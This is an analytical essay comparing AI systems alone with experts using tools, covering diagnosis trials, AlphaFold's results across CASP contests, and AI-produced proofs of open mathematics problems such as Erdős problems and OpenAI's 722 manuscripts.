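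These trials count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than the people who use it. On written cases, AI alone often scored higher than doctors who had the same or a similar system. The claim can still hold if it is about what people could achieve once they learned when to defer to the AI, and the Everett trial suggests that part of the problem can be fixed. But doctors in that trial only came close to the AI's score, and the trial didn't show that they added anything to what the AI could do alone.

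### A pattern beyond medicine

Doctors are not unusual in this respect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

They measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). Teams did better than people alone, with an average effect of +0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with an average effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second baseline is strict, because choosing the higher of two measured scores also selects for a little luck, but it is the natural one for anyone deciding whether to use a team.

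The average effect was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant, but the figure for creation rests on only 34 effects and is not significantly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can hand over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the complete decision and the person then made the final choice. Choosing a diagnosis usually resembles the decision tasks.

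The results differed even more depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team outperformed both, with an average effect of +0.46, but when the AI did, the team performed worse than the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.54.

The meta-analysis describes two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI system was right about 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, as AI overtakes the people in a field, they will tend to make its results worse unless they change how they work with it.

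Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference on average, though developers often add them to help people decide when to defer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and suggested a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better team results when participants found out whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. Because the studies may have differed in other ways, the paper recommends experiments that vary the feedback directly.

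The meta-analysis provides little evidence about today's chatbots because its search for experiments ended in June 2023. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which doctors with language models outperformed doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis. The effects varied widely, and the risk of bias was substantial. The comparison also didn't include AI alone, so it can't show whether the doctors contributed anything.

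### What written cases leave out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued from such results that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors with AI in the "cognitive" parts of medicine. These include taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests and prescribing treatment. The four expect human correction to make a superior system worse. The co-authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, the head of Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026), so both may have a financial interest in the outcome.

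The physician Robert Wachter, by contrast, expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class". John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anybody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. This is a fair question about what patients want, but it doesn't show whether doctors or AI make fewer mistakes.

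A stronger reply is that the tests cover only the last part of diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't justify diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, because human clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in the written cases. Someone had also interviewed and examined the patients beforehand, so the "AI alone" score depends partly on human work.

AI systems can now do some of the earlier work too. In a 2025 trial that the *Nature Medicine* comment lists, Google's AMIE interviewed actors playing patients and ranked the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for 20 primary care doctors. But the interviews were by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors. *Beyond autonomy* objects that AMIE had no real patients and no clinical responsibility. A 2026 study in *Science* came closer to practice by using 76 real emergency cases. OpenAI's o1 gave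 an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for the doctors, though the model saw only text and no scans.

Asking questions may thus not remain a human advantage for long. Physical examination is a safer example, since a chatbot can't feel a swollen abdomen. But the doctor who examines the patient doesn't have to make the diagnosis. She could enter her findings and leave the conclusion to the AI, and her work would be essential even if she never improved on that conclusion. Dividing the job avoids the problem of deciding when to override the AI, but it is largely untested. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but not statistically significant.

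Doctors may also contribute in ways that a diagnosis score doesn't measure. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites earlier research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors, at a higher projected cost. It also cites a study of real outpatient care in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI system. A doctor who rejects half of the AI's proposed tests might lose points in a written exam but spare the patient expense and discomfort.

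Responsibility is harder to weigh against accuracy. Patients and courts may want a person to answer for a wrong diagnosis, which could justify keeping a doctor in charge even if the AI alone made fewer errors. But her approval doesn't by itself make the diagnoses more accurate. Accuracy stays the same as the AI's alone if she approves every answer unread, and falls if she overrules the AI when it is right.

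## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold against expert teams with software

Protein structure prediction offers a much stronger human baseline than Microsoft's study, in which the doctors could not use a search engine. Experts in the field compete in a regular contest where they can use any software and have weeks to answer. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, beat all of them by a wide margin.

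A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, myoglobin can store oxygen in muscle because it has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the oxygen binds to the iron.

Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply, but finding its shape is slow and expensive. The traditional method is to grow a crystal of the protein and work out the shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Structure prediction is the attempt to compute the shape from the sequence instead.

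### How the contest works

The contest is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have just determined a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence and keep the structure secret. The competitors predict the structure, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental result. The answers aren't online, so the organisers don't need to ban search engines.

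Some competitors enter a *server*, a program that receives the sequence and returns a prediction with no human help. Others enter as expert groups, who can combine several programs, read up on the protein and choose between candidate shapes by hand. In 2020 groups had three weeks per target, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Under the current rules in CASP's *Questions and Answers*, experts usually have two weeks, while targets reserved for servers have a 72-hour deadline. Each team may submit up to five models of a structure.

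The expert groups are tool-augmented humans working in good conditions, with specialist knowledge, time, software and a strong wish to win. For much of CASP's history they did better than the servers, but the gap had begun to close long before AlphaFold. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that the servers' accuracy was approaching that of human teams.

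CASP's main score for single proteins is the GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the experimental one and compares the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, the score is the average of the four percentages.

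Suppose a model puts 70% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8. Its score is (70 + 90 + 98 + 100)/4 = 89.5. Researchers informally treat a model that scores about 90 as comparable to an experimental structure, because experiments also have errors.

### AlphaFold 1 and 2 against the experts

From the mid-1990s until 2016, predictions improved slowly and the difficult proteins remained out of reach, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. The first AlphaFold won the thirteenth CASP in 2018. Andrew Senior and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2020 that it had produced accurate models for 24 of the 43 hardest protein sections, those with no known structure to use as a *template*, compared with 14 for the next best method.

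AlphaFold won clearly, but its rivals were still competitive. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, nevertheless described a "broad sense of existential angst" among his colleagues, who wondered whether their field had a future in universities.

At the fourteenth CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, which means most details were right. The second-best models for these targets scored below 60, so their chains took roughly the right course but many details were wrong.

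CASP also ranks groups by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a group's result exceeds the average. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 and the runner-up 1.00. The runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, was a strong opponent. Baker later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

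The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, who didn't yet know the group's name, suspected it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. One target made cheating unlikely because its structure was still unsolved. Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, had X-ray data on this target, a membrane protein from a single-celled organism, but his laboratory had failed for about ten years to turn the data into a structure. Lupas told *Nature* in 2020 that AlphaFold 2's model allowed his laboratory to solve the structure in half an hour. The model scored around 80, and the next best group's scored around 55.

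In some cases AlphaFold 2 may have been more accurate than the official answer. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is a way to study proteins in solution instead of in a crystal. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three targets with NMR data. For two of them, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the raw data at least as well as the structure the experimenters derived from that data. The model did worse on the third, a protein that moves a lot.

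DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as an expert group rather than a server, and its staff intervened on some targets, so the winner was a human-AI team. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Proteins* in 2021 that they had since improved the system to do equally well without intervention. This result came after the contest and was not blind, but it suggests that the staff's corrections were not the main reason for such a large lead.

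### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 had no secret data about proteins. It learned mainly from the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that its rivals used too. Its advantage lay in how it processed the information, in four steps:

1. **Related sequences.** The program searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences in rows, one below the other. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a matching mutation in the other, so two positions that change together are probably close in space. Rival tools used this clue as well, but they usually reduced the rows to statistics first. AlphaFold 2's neural network works on the rows themselves.
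2. **Pairs.** The network also keeps a table with a cell for every pair of amino acids, which makes 90,000 cells for a chain of 300. A part called the Evoformer repeatedly revises the rows and the table, each with the help of the other. It does this through *attention*, an operation in which the network learns which other entries to draw on when it revises one. To revise the cell for amino acids A and B, for example, it consults the cells that link each of them to C, because the three distances have to form a possible triangle.
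3. **Coordinates.** A second part, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece. It starts with all the pieces in one spot, then moves and turns them until they form the protein. AlphaFold 1 and Baker's group had instead predicted distances between amino acids and left it to a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them.
4. **Repetition.** The program feeds its output back in as input. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, it does so three times, and each pass can correct mistakes from the one before.

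The third step also changed how the system learned. A single network turns the rows of sequences into the finished shape, so a misplaced atom during training leads to corrections in every earlier stage. In a method with separate stages, the network learns to predict accurate distances, which is not quite the same as learning to predict accurate shapes.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, which later helped the people who used it.

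AlphaFold won because it used a better method, not because it produced predictions faster, since the expert teams had three weeks per target and fast computers of their own. DeepMind also had more money and computing power to search for a better method. Training the final network took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, not counting the designs the team tried and abandoned.

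### How long the lead lasted

DeepMind outlined its method at the CASP conference at the end of 2020. Baker's group used some of the same ideas to build RoseTTAFold, and reported in *Science* in July 2021 that the program was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published a full description and the code the same month. Researchers with suitable computers could then run AlphaFold 2 themselves, less than eight months after it had beaten them at CASP.

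DeepMind did not enter the fifteenth CASP in 2022, where 162 groups competed. Qubit's *Elképesztően fejlett fehérjekutató algoritmusok versengenek egymással, hogy feltérképezzék a legalapvetőbb biológiai folyamatokat* (2023) reports that the most successful groups all built on AlphaFold 2. Jianyi Yang's group, which had put AlphaFold 2's Evoformer into its own program, came first with a summed z-score of 90.4, slightly ahead of the next two groups. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a biologist then at Harvard, thought that Yang's group might have won because it had found more related sequences, especially for viral proteins.

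Progress was much greater for *complexes*, in which several proteins fit together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one group had a usable model for 31% of the complexes in 2020 and 90% in 2022. In between, DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold retrained on complexes. Most groups built it into their own methods and got better results than it gave by default.

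AlphaFold 2's lead over the experts therefore lasted for one contest. The next contest, two years later, showed that they had caught up by adopting AlphaFold 2, though they could probably have matched it on most single proteins as soon as they had the code. No group reached the same accuracy with the methods the experts had used in 2020, and we don't know how long the lead would have lasted if DeepMind had kept its method secret.

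### What experts still added in 2024

AlphaFold 3 appeared in May 2024, at the start of the sixteenth CASP. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind again did not enter, but the bioinformatician Arne Elofsson submitted predictions from its public AlphaFold 3 server. The contest therefore included predictions made almost entirely by AI, alongside those from groups that could use the same system.

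The table compares the default AlphaFold 3 with the best group in each category. It is based mainly on *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), an overview by the contest's organisers.

| Task | Default AlphaFold 3 | What the best group used |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Slightly behind | AlphaFold with better alignments of related sequences |
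| Protein complexes | Slightly behind | AlphaFold with better alignments |
| Antibodies and their targets | Clearly behind, in a sample of only eight | A physics-based program, many attempts and AlphaFold |
| RNA | Behind, with poor results for nearly everyone unless a related structure was known | A physics-based method combined with AlphaFold 3 |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | Ahead of every group | No group did better overall |

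Predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no target whose fold the field as a whole got wrong. Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw almost no improvement since 2022, and think the predictions for most proteins already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. The groups still improved on their worst cases, which were mostly very large proteins.

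Yang-Server, the best entry for single proteins, was automatic. It beat the default AlphaFold 3 because Yang's group had designed a better way of preparing the input, including a way to choose which part of a long sequence to model. People improved the results by building this scaffold around AlphaFold in advance, rather than by correcting individual predictions. The expert groups had more time but still could not improve on the server.

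The assessments of complexes seem to disagree about how much experts added. Zhang and colleagues write that the top groups significantly outperformed the default versions of AlphaFold, while the organisers call the improvement slight. Elofsson (2025) reports a result in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that could reconcile them. The AlphaFold 3 server was about as good as the best methods when comparing the model each group ranked first, but slightly behind when comparing the best of each group's five models.

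The experts could thus produce better models than the default system but had trouble identifying them. Even PEZYFoldings, the group best at choosing, picked out its own best model for only about 60% of the targets. To help groups without much computing power, a team called MassiveFold gave everyone about 8,000 ready-made AlphaFold models for many of the targets. This improved some of the weaker groups' results, but in general it didn't bring predictions closer to the experimentally determined structures.

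For single proteins, ranking the models in this collection by AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores identified better ones than the selection methods other groups had developed. A person trying to improve on AlphaFold by choosing among its predictions is therefore often better off using those scores.

A skilled team with AlphaFold 2 could match AlphaFold 3 in its default form on protein complexes. Elofsson found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better, but the difference disappeared when people ran AlphaFold 2 a very large number of times with variations.

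Expert teams did best against AlphaFold at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. An antibody is an immune protein that attaches to a particular target, such as part of a virus. The two have no long shared evolutionary history, so the related sequences that AlphaFold relies on contain little information about where they touch. The group kozakovvajda succeeded on more than 60% of these antibody problems, well ahead of AlphaFold 3 even when other people ran it many times.

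This group started from traditional *docking*, in which a program uses physics to look for ways two shapes could fit together. According to the organisers, the group then sampled and refined the results with several versions of AlphaFold. They add that it's unclear how much of the success came from the docking, and that scores were poor on three of the eight targets. Still, the experts combined AlphaFold with a method it lacked, and the result was clearly better than AlphaFold's own.

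RNA is a chain molecule like a protein, but it has different building blocks and far fewer structures available for training. The best group again combined physics with AlphaFold 3. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* compared the predictions with simply copying the most similar known structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, automated servers scored on average 0.067 lower than the copy in earlier contests and 0.022 higher in 2024. The assessment still rates the servers below modelling guided by people, who add more when the AI is weak, as they do in diagnosis.

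For small molecules, by contrast, AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every group that took part. The organisers had run it as a control. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, roughly the accuracy a chemist needs to decide which compound to make next, so only about half of its predictions were good enough. The test was also fairly easy, because most of the targets were well-known drug targets. The groups may not have been able to use AlphaFold 3 themselves, because DeepMind's public server accepted only a short list of small molecules at the time, so the result is a poor test of whether people with AlphaFold 3 would do worse than AlphaFold 3 alone.

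### The 2026 contest

The organisers changed the seventeenth CASP in response to these results. CASP (2026) states that the main goal is now to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning has yet to deliver, such as antibodies and RNA. The CASP call for targets advised laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can already model well is probably not worth submitting.

Choosing targets that are hard for AlphaFold 3 makes sense for a contest meant to advance the field, but it makes the results less useful for comparing AlphaFold with experts. The experts' additions will look more valuable than they are for an ordinary protein. CASP still attracted many experts, listing 195 expert groups and 74 servers as registered in mid-season, up from 161 and 48 in its 2024 figures.

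The first results came out at the end of November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including in single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, then selects among the structures they produce. The supercomputer centre itself supplied the news, and the report gives ranks without scores, so it doesn't show how far the team was ahead of AlphaFold 3 or how many antibodies it got right.

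EnsembleFold suggests that people still build the winning methods around existing predictors. Other AI systems might eventually do some of this work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, could predict structures. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, the agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures and much worse without it. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts, a weakness the expert groups also had in 2024.

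### A better opponent or a better tool

A useful comparison has to set AlphaFold 2 against people who don't have it or against people who use it, and CASP provides some evidence on both. People with tools built AlphaFold 2, but they also built every other AI system so far, including the chess engines that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception. If the builders counted as part of the human side, no AI could ever beat people with tools.

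In 2020, AlphaFold 2 was far better at predicting protein structures than people who didn't have it. This counts against any general argument that trained teams with ordinary software are close to the limit. The teams in CASP had decades of experience and regular feedback on their accuracy, but they were still far from the limit, as correspondence chess players were before strong engines. In structure prediction, experimental error sets that limit, and a different method got close to it within two contests.

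Narayanan and Kapoor made no prediction about proteins. Most of the proteins in the contest have a stable shape that their sequence largely determines, so the irreducible error is small, unlike in elections. The experts' failure in 2020 therefore doesn't show that forecasters are equally far from the limit of their accuracy.

The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor much better when AlphaFold is compared with people who use it. In 2022 and 2024, the best groups using AlphaFold did at least as well as AlphaFold run with its default settings in nearly every category. Doctors using AI, by contrast, often did worse than the AI alone. One likely reason is that the structure experts seldom overruled the system on a hunch. Instead, they gave it better input, ran it many more times, or added a second method where they knew it was weak, and they usually had its confidence scores to guide them.

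These comparisons somewhat overstate the experts' performance because they pick the best of about a hundred groups after the results are known. A biologist who needs a structure can't know in advance which group will be best. Since the AlphaFold 3 server roughly matched the best methods on first-ranked models of complexes, many of the other groups presumably did worse than the server. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* recommends AlphaFold 3 to many users because it is easy to use and accurate, but notes that experts can often produce better models by intervening.

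As in medicine, the score does not measure all of the experts' work. Biologists decide which protein matters for a disease, and laboratories determine the structures that CASP uses to check predictions.

The experts could benefit from AlphaFold only because DeepMind let them use it. DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, and at first kept the model's weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) confidential. Researchers can now download them for some non-commercial purposes, but only at DeepMind's discretion. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's scientific work, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against the commercial drug research of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

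AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to build an open equivalent of AlphaFold. Understanding AI reports that the work required millions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that drug companies helped pay for it because they did not want to depend on Google. The argument from tools depends on people having access to the AI system they are competing with. But rivals had to wait months for AlphaFold 2's code, and some are now paying for a replacement for AlphaFold 3.

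## Open problems in mathematics and research

At CASP, the experts and AlphaFold worked on the same proteins at the same time. With an open problem in mathematics, people have already tried and failed to solve it, sometimes for decades. They could use every tool of their day, from libraries and colleagues to computers that do algebra or search through millions of cases. An AI system that solves such a problem has therefore done something that tool-augmented humans tried to do and couldn't. It is also unlikely to have copied the answer, because the literature contains no complete solution for a model to reproduce, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

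Using open problems biases the comparison in the AI's favor, because a problem stays open only if everybody fails to solve it. The human score is therefore zero by construction, and an AI system that solves 3 problems in 100 beats it, even though the same system might fail at many questions that mathematicians answered last year. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has the opposite bias. Its contributors supply questions from their own research that they have answered but not published, so the human score is perfect by construction. Four AI systems took part in the second round, and expert referees gave at least one of them a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

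The human attempts also came before the AI system that solved the problem, so they don't show what mathematicians could have done with its help.

### How hard had anybody tried?

A problem can stay open because it is hard or because few people have looked at it. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed many problems of both kinds. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects Erdős's problems on a website, which listed 1,217 in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. By then the problems had become a popular test for AI.

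Bloom had criticised this use of his list. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure until his website publicised them, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, each the subject of many earlier papers. One is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

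For most problems, nobody has recorded the failed attempts. One problem in another collection, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open problems, has a better documented history. Human Progress quotes Epoch's account, in which Will Brian and Paul Larson stated a conjecture in 2019 and failed to prove it, both then and in several later attempts, before an AI system solved it. This is a real test against two specialists, but not against a whole field.

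### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, asked Bloom to pick the unsolved Erdős problems he considered most significant and difficult. He chose 68, all open in August 2026 (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each had to be important enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

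In the official test, a model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. It works inside a scaffold that provides helper agents, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. The model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement, without adding assumptions.

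Bloom chose the questions, nobody guided the work and a computer checked the answers. The test therefore isolates AI's own ability better than the medical trials, where clinicians had prepared the cases. But it is stricter than the test most mathematicians face, because they don't have to write their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before translating it into Lean.

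A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The count for Astra excludes a third problem it solved in the same run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time, and Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the cost of that solution as $405.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different versions of the scaffold. These attempts don't count towards the score, but they brought the number of solved problems to five.

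| Problem (number on Bloom's website) | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums (1) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable (74) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Primes that divide the sums of pairs (126) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees in graphs with many lines (548) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
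| Growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern (571) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Counting the failures, that is an average of at least $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any. A larger budget helped, but Astra could not solve most of the problems on the list at these prices.

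Problem 548 is an example of what people had missed. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must contain every tree with *k* points. For example, a graph with 10 points and 11 lines should contain every tree with 4 points.

Astra proved this by counting the same thing in two ways. It counted the ways to put a graph's points in order and then mark a later point that shares a line with the first. For a graph with *n* points and *m* lines, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. Astra then showed that if the graph does not contain the tree, there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. Dividing both by (*n* − 1)! gives 2*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*, so a graph without the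 tree has at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines.

Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding this argument, which Adamczewski and Bloom call surprisingly short. Like the correspondence chess players whose errors only a later engine revealed, they couldn't have known how close a better answer was. The proof also shows that even an expert can't be sure in advance which problems need a deep new idea, a risk Bloom acknowledged when he selected them.

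The first scores soon became outdated. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. A single OpenAI release had solved many of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, on subjects from number theory to theoretical computer science. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

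*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the real success rate could be higher. It could also be lower if more of the proofs turn out to be wrong. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help to establish the rate.

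People seem to have guided the model very little. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. But only ten of the results came with their prompts, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account for the rest.

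The single-prompt account also does not cover the most admired result. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function, which are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians previously had no fixed limit below 1. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that this would be an "instant Fields Medal" for a human (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). OpenAI lists the result among the exceptions to its fixed procedure, and a person edited the text for readability.

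It is less clear who chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suspected that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked.

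About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For the others, readers have to check the argument themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to correct or clarify them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks that some of the unformalized proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

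A computer can check that a Lean proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. In Epoch's test, Bloom reviewed the newly formalized statements, and the models could not change any of them. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match for OpenAI's release.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. The solution came with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.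 If so, the Lean check supports the claim that the problem is solved but doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

Independent reviewers have begun checking some newer claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be at certain problems. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists are coordinating the review, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version so that others could examine them. But it is withholding a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics until a committee of five physicists is satisfied it is correct.

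The manuscripts are slow to read, and some are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the release. The colleague couldn't follow it, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight into the bin.

### Research without a ready-made question

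Somebody, or some system, had already stated each of these problems precisely. Much of research consists of finding such questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) is often much harder than proving them. Solving all 68 Erdős problems would not show that an AI system could find such questions itself.

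*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) came closer to ordinary research by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, so programming was not what held the agents back.

The human baseline was strong in this case because the authors were practising AI researchers who had chosen the questions and presumably had the field's usual software, including AI. But two papers are a small sample, and a researcher who has already answered a question in one way may judge another approach harshly. This kind of work also has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so when authors reject a result, a reader can't run a program to find out whether they were right.

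In August 2026, Anthropic made a different comparison, between its automated alignment researchers (AI agents that look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended) and ideas from 28 human researchers. Anthropic itself warned readers about the comparison. One general reason for caution is that an agent that can run experiments may discard its bad ideas before anyone sees them, while a person who only writes down a proposal cannot test it first. The 28 researchers would count as a tool-augmented baseline only if they had AI agents of their own to test their ideas and the same computing time as Anthropic's agents.

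### Choosing questions and judging answers

To measure how much mathematicians contribute to solving problems, somebody would have to test an AI system on the same problems with and without a mathematician, on the same budget. Neither Epoch's test nor OpenAI's release includes this comparison. Mathematicians may well add something, as the structure experts at CASP did when they gave AlphaFold better input, but the results so far show only what AI can do without them.

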